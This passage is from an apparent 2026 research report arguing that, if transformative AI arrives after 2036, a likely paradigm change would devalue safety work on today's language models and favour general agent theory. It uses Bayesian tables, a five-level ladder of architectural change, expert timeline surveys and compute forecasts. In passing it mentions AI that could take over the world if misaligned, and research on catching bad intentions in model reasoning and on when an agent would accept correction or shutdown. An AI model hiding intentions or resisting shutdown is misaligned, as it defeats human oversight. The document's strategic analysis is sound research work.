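# Late AI, New Paradigms and the Case for General Theories of Agents

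## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially ones more capable than today's, from doing serious harm. Most people in the field now work on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A much smaller group works on theory that should hold for any system that pursues goals, whatever it is made of. How much effort each kind of work deserves depends partly on when very powerful AI arrives, and there is an argument that a late arrival favours the theoretical work.

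The argument starts from the enormous sums companies are putting into one method of building AI. If that method is good enough, very powerful AI should come fairly soon. If many years go by without it, a likely reason is that the method fell short and somebody had to supplement or replace it. Much of the safety research on today's models would then concern systems nobody builds any more, while a theory of agents in general would still apply. So anyone who thinks very powerful AI is reasonably likely to arrive late has a reason to fund some work on that theory.

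As premises:

1. Late worlds are disproportionately worlds of paradigm change.
2. Such a change devalues architecture-specific safety work.
3. Agent theory keeps its value.
4. Late worlds matter enough, and theory takes long enough, that this should affect research now.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over the date it arrives. An early world is a possible future in which transformative AI arrives before a stated cut-off, here 2036, and a late world is one in which it arrives after.

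Premise 1 holds if the share of worlds with a new paradigm is clearly higher among late worlds than among early ones, even if most late worlds don't contain one. It would fail if delays mostly had other causes, such as regulation or a war that cut off the supply of chips.

A simple calculation combines the first three premises. The transfer of a research result is the share of its value that survives when another kind of AI replaces the kind it came from. If *c* is the probability of a paradigm change and *τ* is the transfer, the result keeps on average a share 1 − *c* + *cτ* of its value. Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 0.6 in late worlds and 0.1 in early ones, and that transfer is 0.25 for work on today's models and 0.9 for theory. In early worlds the two kinds of work keep similar shares of their value, 0.93 and 0.99. In late worlds they keep 0.55 and 0.94, so the share is about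 70% larger for theory. Theory can still be the less valuable work in late worlds if it was worth much less to begin with. For example, if an hour of theory was worth half an hour of work on today's models before any change, the comparison in late worlds is 0.47 for theory against 0.55 for work on today's models.

Premise 4 is meant to answer someone who accepts all of this but still ignores theory because they think early worlds are more urgent or the theory can wait. It depends partly on leverage, meaning how much good a unit of work does if a given scenario occurs, and partly on how many years a theory needs to mature.

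### Two kinds of safety work

Nearly all leading AI systems come from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a web of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it by gradient descent, repeatedly nudging all the weights in the direction that reduces the network's error. An LLM is a deep-learning system that engineers first train on a huge amount of data, mostly text, usually to predict the next word or piece of a word. After this stage, called pretraining, they refine it with further training, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a computer can check. Almost all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017 whose "attention" layers let each position in a text use information from other positions.

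Architecture-specific safety work is safety research whose results depend on how today's models are built or trained. Two examples:

- labelling the individual neurons of a network with the concepts they respond to;
- reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, to catch bad intentions.

In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz described in his newsletter *AI #191* a new claim that most neurons have a single meaning and that researchers could feasibly label them one by one. He thought people had overreacted to it but still called it excellent news. Its value depends on powerful AI continuing to consist of neurons of that sort.

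Even a modest change that requires no new kind of network can matter. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on models that keep learning after release, notes that some alignment research assumes frozen weights, which stop changing once training ends. If companies start letting models rewrite their own weights in use, a safety test done at release will describe an earlier version of the model.

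Agent theory, or agent foundations, is the mathematical and philosophical study of what holds for any system that pursues goals, whatever its construction. Again two examples:

- von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility;
- attempts to state the conditions under which a goal-directed system would let people correct it or switch it off.

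Neither refers to neurons, text or training, and premise 3 depends on that. But an engineer may learn very little about a particular agent from a theorem that covers every possible one.

### How large a change

A paradigm change occurs when companies replace, or add substantially to, the method they use to build the most capable AI. The term is so broad that two people can agree that "a new paradigm" is coming and still expect quite different machines.

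In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers a good way to make the term "new paradigm" precise. He lists the discoveries that led to current chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and written-out reasoning in 2024. He then treats the list as an evolutionary tree, in which today's chatbots all share a recent common ancestor. The useful question about some future, more general AI is how far back its most recent common ancestor with an LLM lies.

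The table turns that idea into a ladder of five levels.

| Level | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A new layer inside a transformer | One component | The overall design, pretraining and gradient descent | A cheaper form of attention |
| 2. A non-transformer network | The whole network design | Pretraining on human data, gradient descent | Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention |
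| 3. A system not pretrained on human data | Where the system's knowledge comes from | Neural networks, gradient descent | AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing itself |
| 4. Learning without gradient descent | The rule that adjusts the weights | Neural networks | Brain-like rules in which each connection adjusts to local signals |
| 5. A system not built on neural networks | Nearly everything | Digital computers, perhaps | The expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on hand-written rules |

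The order is rough, since a designer can skip a rung, for example by training a transformer on no human data. A designer can also combine old and new parts, which is why the definition includes supplementation.

Some proposals called paradigms do not fit on the ladder. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), which Jensen, Danks and colleagues wrote for a task force of American computer scientists, counts symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning as earlier paradigms, each eventually superseded by newer ones. It then describes six candidates for the next paradigm. Embodied AI, which learns through a physical body, comes close to level 3. Neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit logic, goes part of the way to level 5. Neuromorphic AI builds imitation neurons in hardware, and whether it reaches level 4 depends on how those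 neurons learn. But multi-agent AI and human-centred AI are mainly about how to arrange systems and people, and one could pursue either with today's LLMs.

The level of change matters a great deal to the argument, because higher levels make premise 1 less plausible and premise 2 more plausible. Engineers make level 1 changes all the time, in early worlds as much as late ones, and most safety research still applies afterwards. A level 5 change would replace neural networks, so almost everything researchers know about their insides would no longer apply, and premise 2 would be close to certain. But it is much harder to believe that a delay of ten or fifteen years would usually mean the end of neural networks. The argument needs a level at which a change is both a plausible cause of delay and a real loss to current safety work. Level 3 looks like the best candidate, and two of the best-known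 sceptics about LLMs favour changes at roughly that level.

### What the sceptics expect

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He objects to LLMs as a route to human-level AI, an idea he called "complete BS" in a talk that Brown University (2026) wrote up in April. He still held this view in the autumn, when he spoke at an event in Seoul that The Korea Times covered in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He granted that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics, but said they do so because such sequences are predictable. He said the physical world is less predictable, and that there are no robots that can do what a ten-year-old does and no fully self-driving cars, although a teenager learns to drive in hours.

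He wants to build "world models" instead, which predict what the world will be like after a given action, so that they can compare the predicted results of several actions and pick the best. He calls his design the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that an LLM predicts the raw data itself, word by word, whereas a JEPA system first compresses the data into a more abstract state and discards needless detail. A system watching a road would try to predict where the car ahead is going and ignore the individual leaves on the trees behind it. JEPA systems train on video, audio, images and scientific data, much of which LLM developers tend to ignore.

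This puts LeCun at about level 3. The fit is loose, since people film the videos, but the knowledge no longer comes mainly from human writing. Everything above that level stays the same. JEPA systems are neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and published versions for images and video use transformers. But he expects safety to work differently. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are controllable and safe by design, which he contrasts with LLMs, whose makers rely on fine-tuning. If he is right, research on fine-tuning models to behave well is among the work most exposed to premise 2.

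Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how machines might reproduce the brain's learning, also expects something close to level 3, and probably a sharper break than LeCun does. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025 and plan for 2026, he guesses that LLM-like training will level off before it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. He expects "brain-like AGI" to get there instead, through a type of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that nobody has yet invented. In this type, the system learns a model of the world and plans with it, while one part chooses actions and another judges how good the outcome is likely to be. He sees it as closer to the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than to LLMs. Those programs learned by gradient descent, but brains may well not, at least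 in the same form, so his expectation could turn out to be level 4. He seems to have kept this view, since *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from 2026, lists brain-like AGI among its topics as a "qualitatively different" next generation.

Byrnes also draws a practical conclusion, which differs from that of the four premises. He says that because nobody knows which algorithm will produce AGI, different safety researchers should prepare for different classes of algorithm, and that far too few work on the brain-like class. That work would still be specific to an architecture. Premises 1 and 2 therefore support some kind of hedging, but not necessarily agent theory. A theorist still has to show that one general theory is a better hedge than several specific bets.

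Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is the hardest to place. He has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough on their own, and he favours neurosymbolic hybrids, in which a network recognises patterns and classical, rule-based software helps with planning and reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026), Marcus repeated his view that LLMs are only one form of deep learning and that deep learning is not dead. He was encouraged by an experiment in which Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University tested a hybrid and LLM-style models for robots on a stacking puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, a version new to all of them, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others failed. Marcus grants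 that the result is narrow because the hybrid was purpose-built.

On the ladder, Marcus expects neural networks to stay and a part from level 5 to be added. His statements since then seem to conflict. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, testers found that it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games to solve them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this extraordinarily vindicating, though not proof of AGI. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports an interview of 7 November in which he said that companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 without admitting it, that these additions are "patches", and that the field must start from zero. He probably wants a new design that uses the existing components.

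His complaint raises the possibility, awkward for premise 1, that the change has already happened. The software around a model, its harness, controls what the model sees, runs its tools and checks its work. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. Harnesses make a large difference to results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games new to the model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to it. But models have also improved a great deal without an adapted harness. The best score with the minimal one rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. The model inside a harness is still an LLM, so research on LLMs still applies to it. A harness is a kind of supplement, but it does not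 do the damage that premise 2 describes, whereas a hybrid in which the symbolic part took over the reasoning would do that damage.

The sceptics also disagree with one another. According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for reinforcement learning, told the same reporter that adding hand-crafted symbols is probably a mistake. This slightly strengthens the case for general theory, because people who share a low opinion of LLMs still cannot say which successor safety researchers should prepare for.

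Many people expect no break. In February, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, repeated his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training. But in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 specialists thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Most of the progress just described came after that survey, and the respondents might well answer differently now.

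### An early statement of the reasoning

The link between AI's late arrival, new architectures and theory is older than LLMs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, described it in the abstract for a $119,670 research grant, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's website as *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*. That page is dated February 2023, but it is a repost. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) had already included the same text, and the grant was part of the Institute's first round, which *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) described as recent on 4 July 2015.

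Cotton-Barratt was writing about two years before the transformer. He thought that superintelligent AI was probably many years off and did not expect its builders to use the architectures of the day, so he thought safety researchers might do well to focus on long-term capabilities. In his view, direct work on safety was the better choice if human-level AI was coming soon, while "theoretical work and capability building", by which he meant building the research community's own capacity, mattered more for distant scenarios. His expectation about architectures has come true in part, since the leading systems of 2026 do not use the network designs of 2015. But they are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so this was a level 2 change on the ladder.

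Cotton-Barratt also recognized two objections to the conclusion. One was "near-sightedness", meaning that people are better at answering questions close at hand and so worse at telling which work will be useful in more distant scenarios. The other was that work on a distant problem can happen later, when more people will be available to do it, whereas work on a near problem can only happen now. He planned to put all this into one model of what an extra unit of resources achieves, with diminishing returns, a probability distribution over dates, and an estimate of near-sightedness based on how well people had foreseen useful responses to past challenges. His abstract supports theoretical work in general, without singling out agent theory, and treats the balance between near and distant scenarios as something to measure.

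### Current timelines

In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave an unusually broad forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median year is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Somewhat more than half of his probability therefore falls after 2036, the cut-off for a late world.

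Ord compares his forecast with others, though each uses a slightly different threshold. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution is also broad. Ord divides it by American presidential terms and finds 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, which ends in January 2037, and 24% later. One of the best-known advocates of short timelines therefore puts about a quarter of his probability on late worlds.

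Statements from the autumn of 2026 point to much earlier dates. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the chip executive Jensen Huang have both said that AGI is already here, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*. In a survey that Mowshowitz mentions, 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2027. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI who says that people at both companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. None of these is a probability distribution. A belief about what could happen by 2030 is little help in estimating the chance that it takes until 2040, and a Nobel-level discovery can fall well short of transforming civilisation.

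They do suggest that the spring forecasts are now somewhat too late, as does the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, which mostly happened after Ord wrote. His median of 2038 should probably now be earlier. Even Kokotajlo's figures would still leave about a quarter of the probability on late worlds.

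## Why late arrival makes a change of paradigm more likely

There are two reasons to expect a new paradigm more often in late worlds than in early ones. The first is selection. Most worlds where today's methods are good enough will have transformative AI before 2036, so worlds where those methods fell short will make up a larger share of the worlds still without it then. The second is exposure. A longer wait gives researchers more time to find something better, which they could do even if today's methods were good enough.

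### Lateness as evidence

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Let N be the hypothesis that transformative AI needs a new paradigm, S the hypothesis that current methods suffice, and L late arrival. Writing P(N | L) for the probability of N given L, the rule is

P(N | L) = P(L | N) × P(N) / P(L),

where P(L) = P(L | N) × P(N) + P(L | S) × P(S).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that current methods suffice. This person gives late arrival a 20% chance if the methods suffice, since progress could still be slower than expected, and a 70% chance if they don't. Imagining 1,000 worlds in these proportions makes the implications easiest to see.

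| | Early | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| AI needs a new paradigm | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The chance of late arrival is 35%, or 350 worlds in 1,000. Of those, 210 (60%) need a new paradigm, compared with 90 (about 14%) of the 650 early worlds. This person started at 30%, so learning that AI was late would double their probability that it needs a new paradigm, and learning that it was early would roughly halve it. The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them, but they make a convenient baseline.

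The direction of the update depends on one comparison. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by P(N) gives

P(N | L) / P(N) = P(L | N) / P(L).

Since P(L) is a weighted average of P(L | N) and P(L | S), it lies between them. So as long as neither hypothesis is certain, lateness makes a new paradigm more probable exactly when P(L | N) is greater than P(L | S), meaning that late arrival is more likely if AI needs a new paradigm than if it doesn't. If both chances were 70%, lateness would not be evidence either way. Someone who thought a new method would turn up quickly, while scaling up the old one would take decades, should treat lateness as evidence against a new paradigm.

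Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) states that on short timelines, superintelligence is "especially likely to emerge from the current paradigm". The note doesn't derive this claim, but uses it as a reason why early AI might be safer, because models pretrained on human text learn a lot about human values, while a system trained from scratch to win strategy games might not. In the note's scenario for 2035, the field may have hit the limits of the current paradigm and gone through a brief AI winter, or progress may have continued more slowly. This report's cut-off still counts 2035 as early, but the probability of a new paradigm should rise gradually with the date of arrival, with no jump in 2036.

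### How much later a new paradigm would be

The baseline assumes a large gap between the two chances of late arrival, 70% against 20%. Experts who expect a bigger change do tend to expect AGI later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a camp of "scaling maximalists" who expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another camp thinks that deep learning is a sound foundation but insufficient on its own. Its members who want targeted improvements, such as better architectures, expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Those who want a more radical departure may put it in the 2050s or later.

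These camps are ideal types, so they have no probabilities attached. A link between two beliefs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because someone may start with a hunch that AGI is far away, look for a reason, and settle on the shortcomings of LLMs.

LeCun's dates suggest that 70% is too high for the kind of change he wants. Sarma and colleagues cite a post of October 2024 in which he said human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though with a long tail of later dates. A decade from then is 2034, which counts as early. If the chance of late arrival under N is 50% instead of 70%, then 52% of late worlds and 21% of early worlds need a new paradigm, which is a smaller but still substantial gap.

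The baseline also implies a 35% chance of late arrival overall, which is between Kokotajlo's 24% and Ord's somewhat more than half. Other experts expect AGI later still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Together these imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and an 80% chance of later or never. The survey set a high bar for AGI, since more than half the panel had to agree that a system on sale could beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel probably also underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software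 tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but before the survey closed, testers reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic.

Late arrival raises P(N) less for people who already expect it. Because P(L | N) cannot be more than 1, P(N | L) cannot be more than P(N) / P(L). With 30% for a new paradigm and 80% for late arrival, the ceiling is 37.5%. For example, if the chance of late arrival is 75% when current methods suffice and 92% when they don't, a new paradigm is needed in 34% of late worlds and 12% of early ones. This is still the contrast premise 1 requires, but here current methods suffice in most late worlds. Many people with long timelines, however, expect late arrival because they doubt current methods, and their P(N) will be well above 30%.

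Most of the evidence on whether a new paradigm is needed may come well before 2036. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that the main drivers of recent progress depend on growth in computing power and the research workforce, and seem set to continue until at least 2028. A disappointing 2027 would therefore be fairly weak evidence about the limits of the method. One commenter on an essay by Byrnes considered 2030 to 2032 the crucial period. By then, he argued, companies will need to build new chip factories to keep increasing computing power, and they will be running out of easily available pretraining data. If LLMs were going to automate AI research, they should mostly have done so by that point, so a failure would be very strong evidence that a new paradigm is necessary.

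The size of the update depends on how much of the chance of success falls before 2032. This example again starts from 30% for N and assumes that a world that needs a new paradigm has a 90% chance of still waiting in 2032. If a world where LLMs suffice has a 25% chance of still waiting, the probability of N rises to 61%, about what the baseline gives for 2036. If that chance is 50%, the probability of N rises only to 44%. The commenter's own reasons partly support the 50% figure, because a shortage of chip factories would slow AI down even if LLMs were good enough.

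### Which methods would have to fall short

The 30% in the baseline stood for an unspecified new paradigm, but a sensible figure depends heavily on the level of change. The March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed, didn't specify that level. Fortune (2025) presented the result as apparent support for LeCun's view of LLMs. But the question covered all current approaches, not just LLMs, and it was only about making them bigger, not about improving them in other ways. A researcher who thinks LLMs just need a better memory could have given the same answer as one who expects the end of neural networks.

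According to AAAI (2025), the association's report on the survey, 67% of the 475 respondents were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Probably few of them worked at the companies that build the largest models. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, so the 76% very likely comes from fewer than 475 people.

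Another question in the survey bears more directly on the level. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning the rule-based kind that Marcus wants to combine with neural networks. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority did not think neural networks alone could match human intelligence. Taken literally, a system that is at least half symbolic would need a large part from level 5. But nobody can measure what percentage of a system is symbolic, so it is hard to know how literally to take the answer, and an LLM that writes and runs a Python program might already count as half symbolic.

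*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, finds a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm, LLMs with frozen weights, is not enough for human-level AGI. It divides the remedies into two groups. "Evolutions" are changes that many researchers are already working on with the largest models, such as continual learning, much longer memory and training in interactive environments. The report expects some of them to be necessary. "Paradigm shifts" are more dramatic changes, such as entirely new architectures or ways of optimising, and are likely to come when evolutions stop bringing progress.

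On the ladder, the boundary between an evolution and a paradigm shift falls at about level 3. The report counts Mamba, a level 2 change, as an evolution, and pretraining by reinforcement learning as a possible shift. This classification is not quite consistent, because world models appear in both groups, but it shows how three-quarters of a field can say that current approaches won't scale to AGI while few of them expect a paradigm shift.

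Forecasters on Metaculus gave a very different answer to a question about a higher level, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In October 2024, the median probability from 267 forecasters was 95%. The mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have been much more doubtful. This conflicts with the AAAI result less than it seems to, because LeCun's JEPA would count as deep learning, and so, arguably, would a hybrid built around a large neural network. The remaining 5% covers roughly levels 4 and 5.

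The next table keeps the baseline's chances of late arrival, 20% and 70%, and varies only the starting probability.

| Starting probability that AI needs the change | Where it comes from | Among late worlds | Among early worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Metaculus median, for something other than deep learning | 16% | 2% |
| 15% | Metaculus mean, for the same | 38% | 6% |
| 30% | The baseline | 60% | 14% |
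| 75% | A firm sceptic about current methods | 91% | 53% |

Premise 1 holds in every row, since the late figure is always well above the early one. But for someone who agrees with the median forecaster, the chance that a late world has moved beyond deep learning is only 16%. A firm sceptic expects more than half of early worlds to need a new paradigm too, and so has reason to worry about work on today's models whether AI comes early or late.

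Even 16% is probably too high if the other numbers are held fixed, because it is based on only a 20% chance of late arrival whenever deep learning suffices. The worlds where deep learning suffices include those that need a new form of it, such as LeCun's, and these tend to be late. A more consistent version has three cases, with a 70% chance that LLMs and their evolutions suffice, 25% that AI needs a new kind of deep learning, and 5% that it needs something else altogether. If the chance of late arrival is 20% in the first case and 70% in the other two, the three cases make up 40%, 50% and 10% of the late worlds. Raising the chance of late arrival in the third case to 90%, because a bigger change should take longer, increases its share only to about 12%. On these numbers, selection gives good support to the idea that late worlds have a new kind of deep learning, but little to the idea that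 they have no deep learning at all.

Experts have a poor record of predicting which AI methods will succeed. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, published in 2016, surveyed experts on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, letting them choose as many as they liked. Artificial neural networks drew 39.6% of respondents, fewer than integrated cognitive architectures (42.0%) or cognitive science (47.9%). Nearly a third (32.5%) chose methods that were still completely unknown. Neural networks then produced most of the progress of the following decade. This is a reason to give the 76% and the 95% only modest weight. Both figures also predate the advances of 2026, which should have made people more confident in current methods. For LLMs with ordinary improvements, a starting probability of 70% looks defensible, but so would 50%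 or 85%.

### More years, more chances

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that a later arrival leaves more time for AI's paradigm to change. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, he thinks the nine years until then would probably bring major changes in AI's core technologies. His evidence is that nine years before he wrote, there were no LLMs or transformers. This argument doesn't require current methods to fail, but its evidence is a single interval that happens to start just before the most important change in recent AI.

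By the Lindy rule, a method that has lasted *a* years has roughly an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting *t* more, so the chance of a successor within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). This is because we are probably looking at the method at no special point in its life, so the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the method to last another *t* years, that fraction must be below *a*/(*a* + *t*), which has probability *a*/(*a* + *t*).

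| Method | Age in 2026 | Successor by 2030 | By 2036 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 years | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 20% | 38% | 54% |
| Neural networks | about 70 years | 5% | 13% | 21% |

The ages come from Alexander's list of discoveries in Astral Codex Ten. He dates the LLM to the same year as the transformer, so the top row also applies to a level 3 change. He applied the rule himself and got a median wait of nine years for something as revolutionary as the transformer and sixteen for something as revolutionary as deep learning. The rise in the figures along each row matters most for premise 1. If AI arrives in 2045 rather than 2030, the transformer is more than twice as likely to have had a successor by then.

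The answer depends on which age we use. The idea of neural networks is about 70 years old, but they have been the leading method only since deep learning took off around 2010. Counting from then would raise their figure for 2045 from 21% to 54%. A safety researcher presumably cares about which method is in the lead, which favours the shorter age. But neural networks survived decades of neglect, which suggests that they have something lasting to offer.

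The rule also leaves out what we know about the method and the people working on it. Alexander thinks successors will come faster than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will increasingly do the research. 80,000 Hours likewise notes that new drivers of progress have appeared every couple of years. Most of these have been small changes on the ladder or not on it. For example, training LLMs to reason before they answer made them far more capable without replacing the network or the pretraining.

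Alexander also makes a point that counts against exposure. He says new paradigms were useful in the past because they let scaling continue once the old paradigm had stopped turning extra scale into results efficiently. As long as LLMs still improve efficiently with scale, the leading companies won't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one. *From AGI to ASI* gives much the same account of when shifts happen. If this is right, exposure is weakest in worlds where current methods continue to improve, which is where it is supposed to work without help from selection. A method would rarely be replaced unless it had stalled, and much of what the Lindy rule measures would again be selection.

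The history of the transformer suggests that this goes too far. Google switched its translation service to recurrent networks, the previous leading design for text, only in 2016. Those networks were still improving when the transformer overtook them a year later, largely because it trained faster on the same chips. A company can adopt a better design before the old one fails, at least while trials are cheap. A full trial costs far more at today's scale, so exposure is probably real but weaker than the Lindy figures imply.

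We can add exposure to the baseline by using 2030 as the arrival date for early worlds and 2045 for late ones. Selection alone implied that 60% of late worlds and 14% of early ones need a new paradigm. Current methods suffice in the remaining worlds, but 68% of the late ones and 31% of the early ones get a successor anyway, based on the Lindy figures for the transformer. This brings the total share of worlds that change paradigm to 87% for late worlds and 40% for early ones. This counts some changes twice, because the Lindy rule already includes methods that lost their place by failing. Halving the Lindy figures as a crude correction gives totals of 74% and 27%.

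Exposure therefore makes a new paradigm more likely in both late and early worlds, but the gap between them stays at 46 or 47 percentage points. If the baseline is roughly right, the contrast in premise 1 comes almost entirely from selection. Applying the same halved correction to the three-way split gives a 34% chance of a move away from deep learning in late worlds and 12% in early ones. Most of that probability comes from the Lindy rule, and forecasters who put 95% on deep learning evidently don't apply it. Without exposure, the figure for late worlds was 10%, and any figure from there to about a third seems reasonable.

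## Delays without a new paradigm, and new paradigms without delay

The baseline gave late arrival a 20% chance if current methods suffice and a 70% chance if AI needs a new paradigm. The 20% may be too low, because a chip shortage, a treaty or a war could delay AI for a decade even if LLMs were good enough. The 70% may be too high, because a successor to LLMs could arrive so quickly that needing one caused little delay. Either correction weakens lateness as evidence for a new paradigm, and together they can make it evidence against one.

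### When growth in computing slows

AI's recent progress has depended on fast growth in compute, the computing power used to train and run models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the world's stock because it used only 10 to 15% of the total, but no company can do that for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the stock, they will be using about 80% of it within five years. Fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

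Other estimates also point to a slowdown in the late 2020s. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Construction times could also slow growth. A company can buy chips in about six months, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

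The slowdown is still a forecast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A hard limit on computing capacity isn't close either. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, estimates that a shortage of skilled workers will probably keep the world's cumulative capacity below 10³⁶ operations by 2034. The forum analysis *Slowdown After 2028* puts a training run at one of the largest sites of 2026 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, so that limit leaves room for about 250 million such runs. The companies are much more likely to be limited by how fast they can build.

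Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to progress. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. In their model the horizon depends only on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve only through compute spent on experiments. Since horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies

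growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute,

where *c* is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes this, as horizon growth then falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Under OpenAI's spending plans, compute growth slows around 2028, and the formula predicts that AI that completes one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years behind the trend. That means 2036 or later, because the trend could not reach 80% before it reached 50% in 2029. So a world could miss the cut-off even if nothing is wrong with its LLMs. The model excludes the important possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without extra compute, and the evidence for that has grown during 2026.

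### Whether each delay starves the search

A delay gives researchers more years to find a new method, but its cause may also take away what they need to find one.

Scarce compute has some of both effects. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that export controls had cut off from the best chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes the savings to a leaner form of attention, a design that runs only part of the network for each word, and lower-precision arithmetic. Scarcity led DeepSeek to make the transformer more efficient, but these savings are at level 1 of the ladder or below it, far from a replacement for the transformer.

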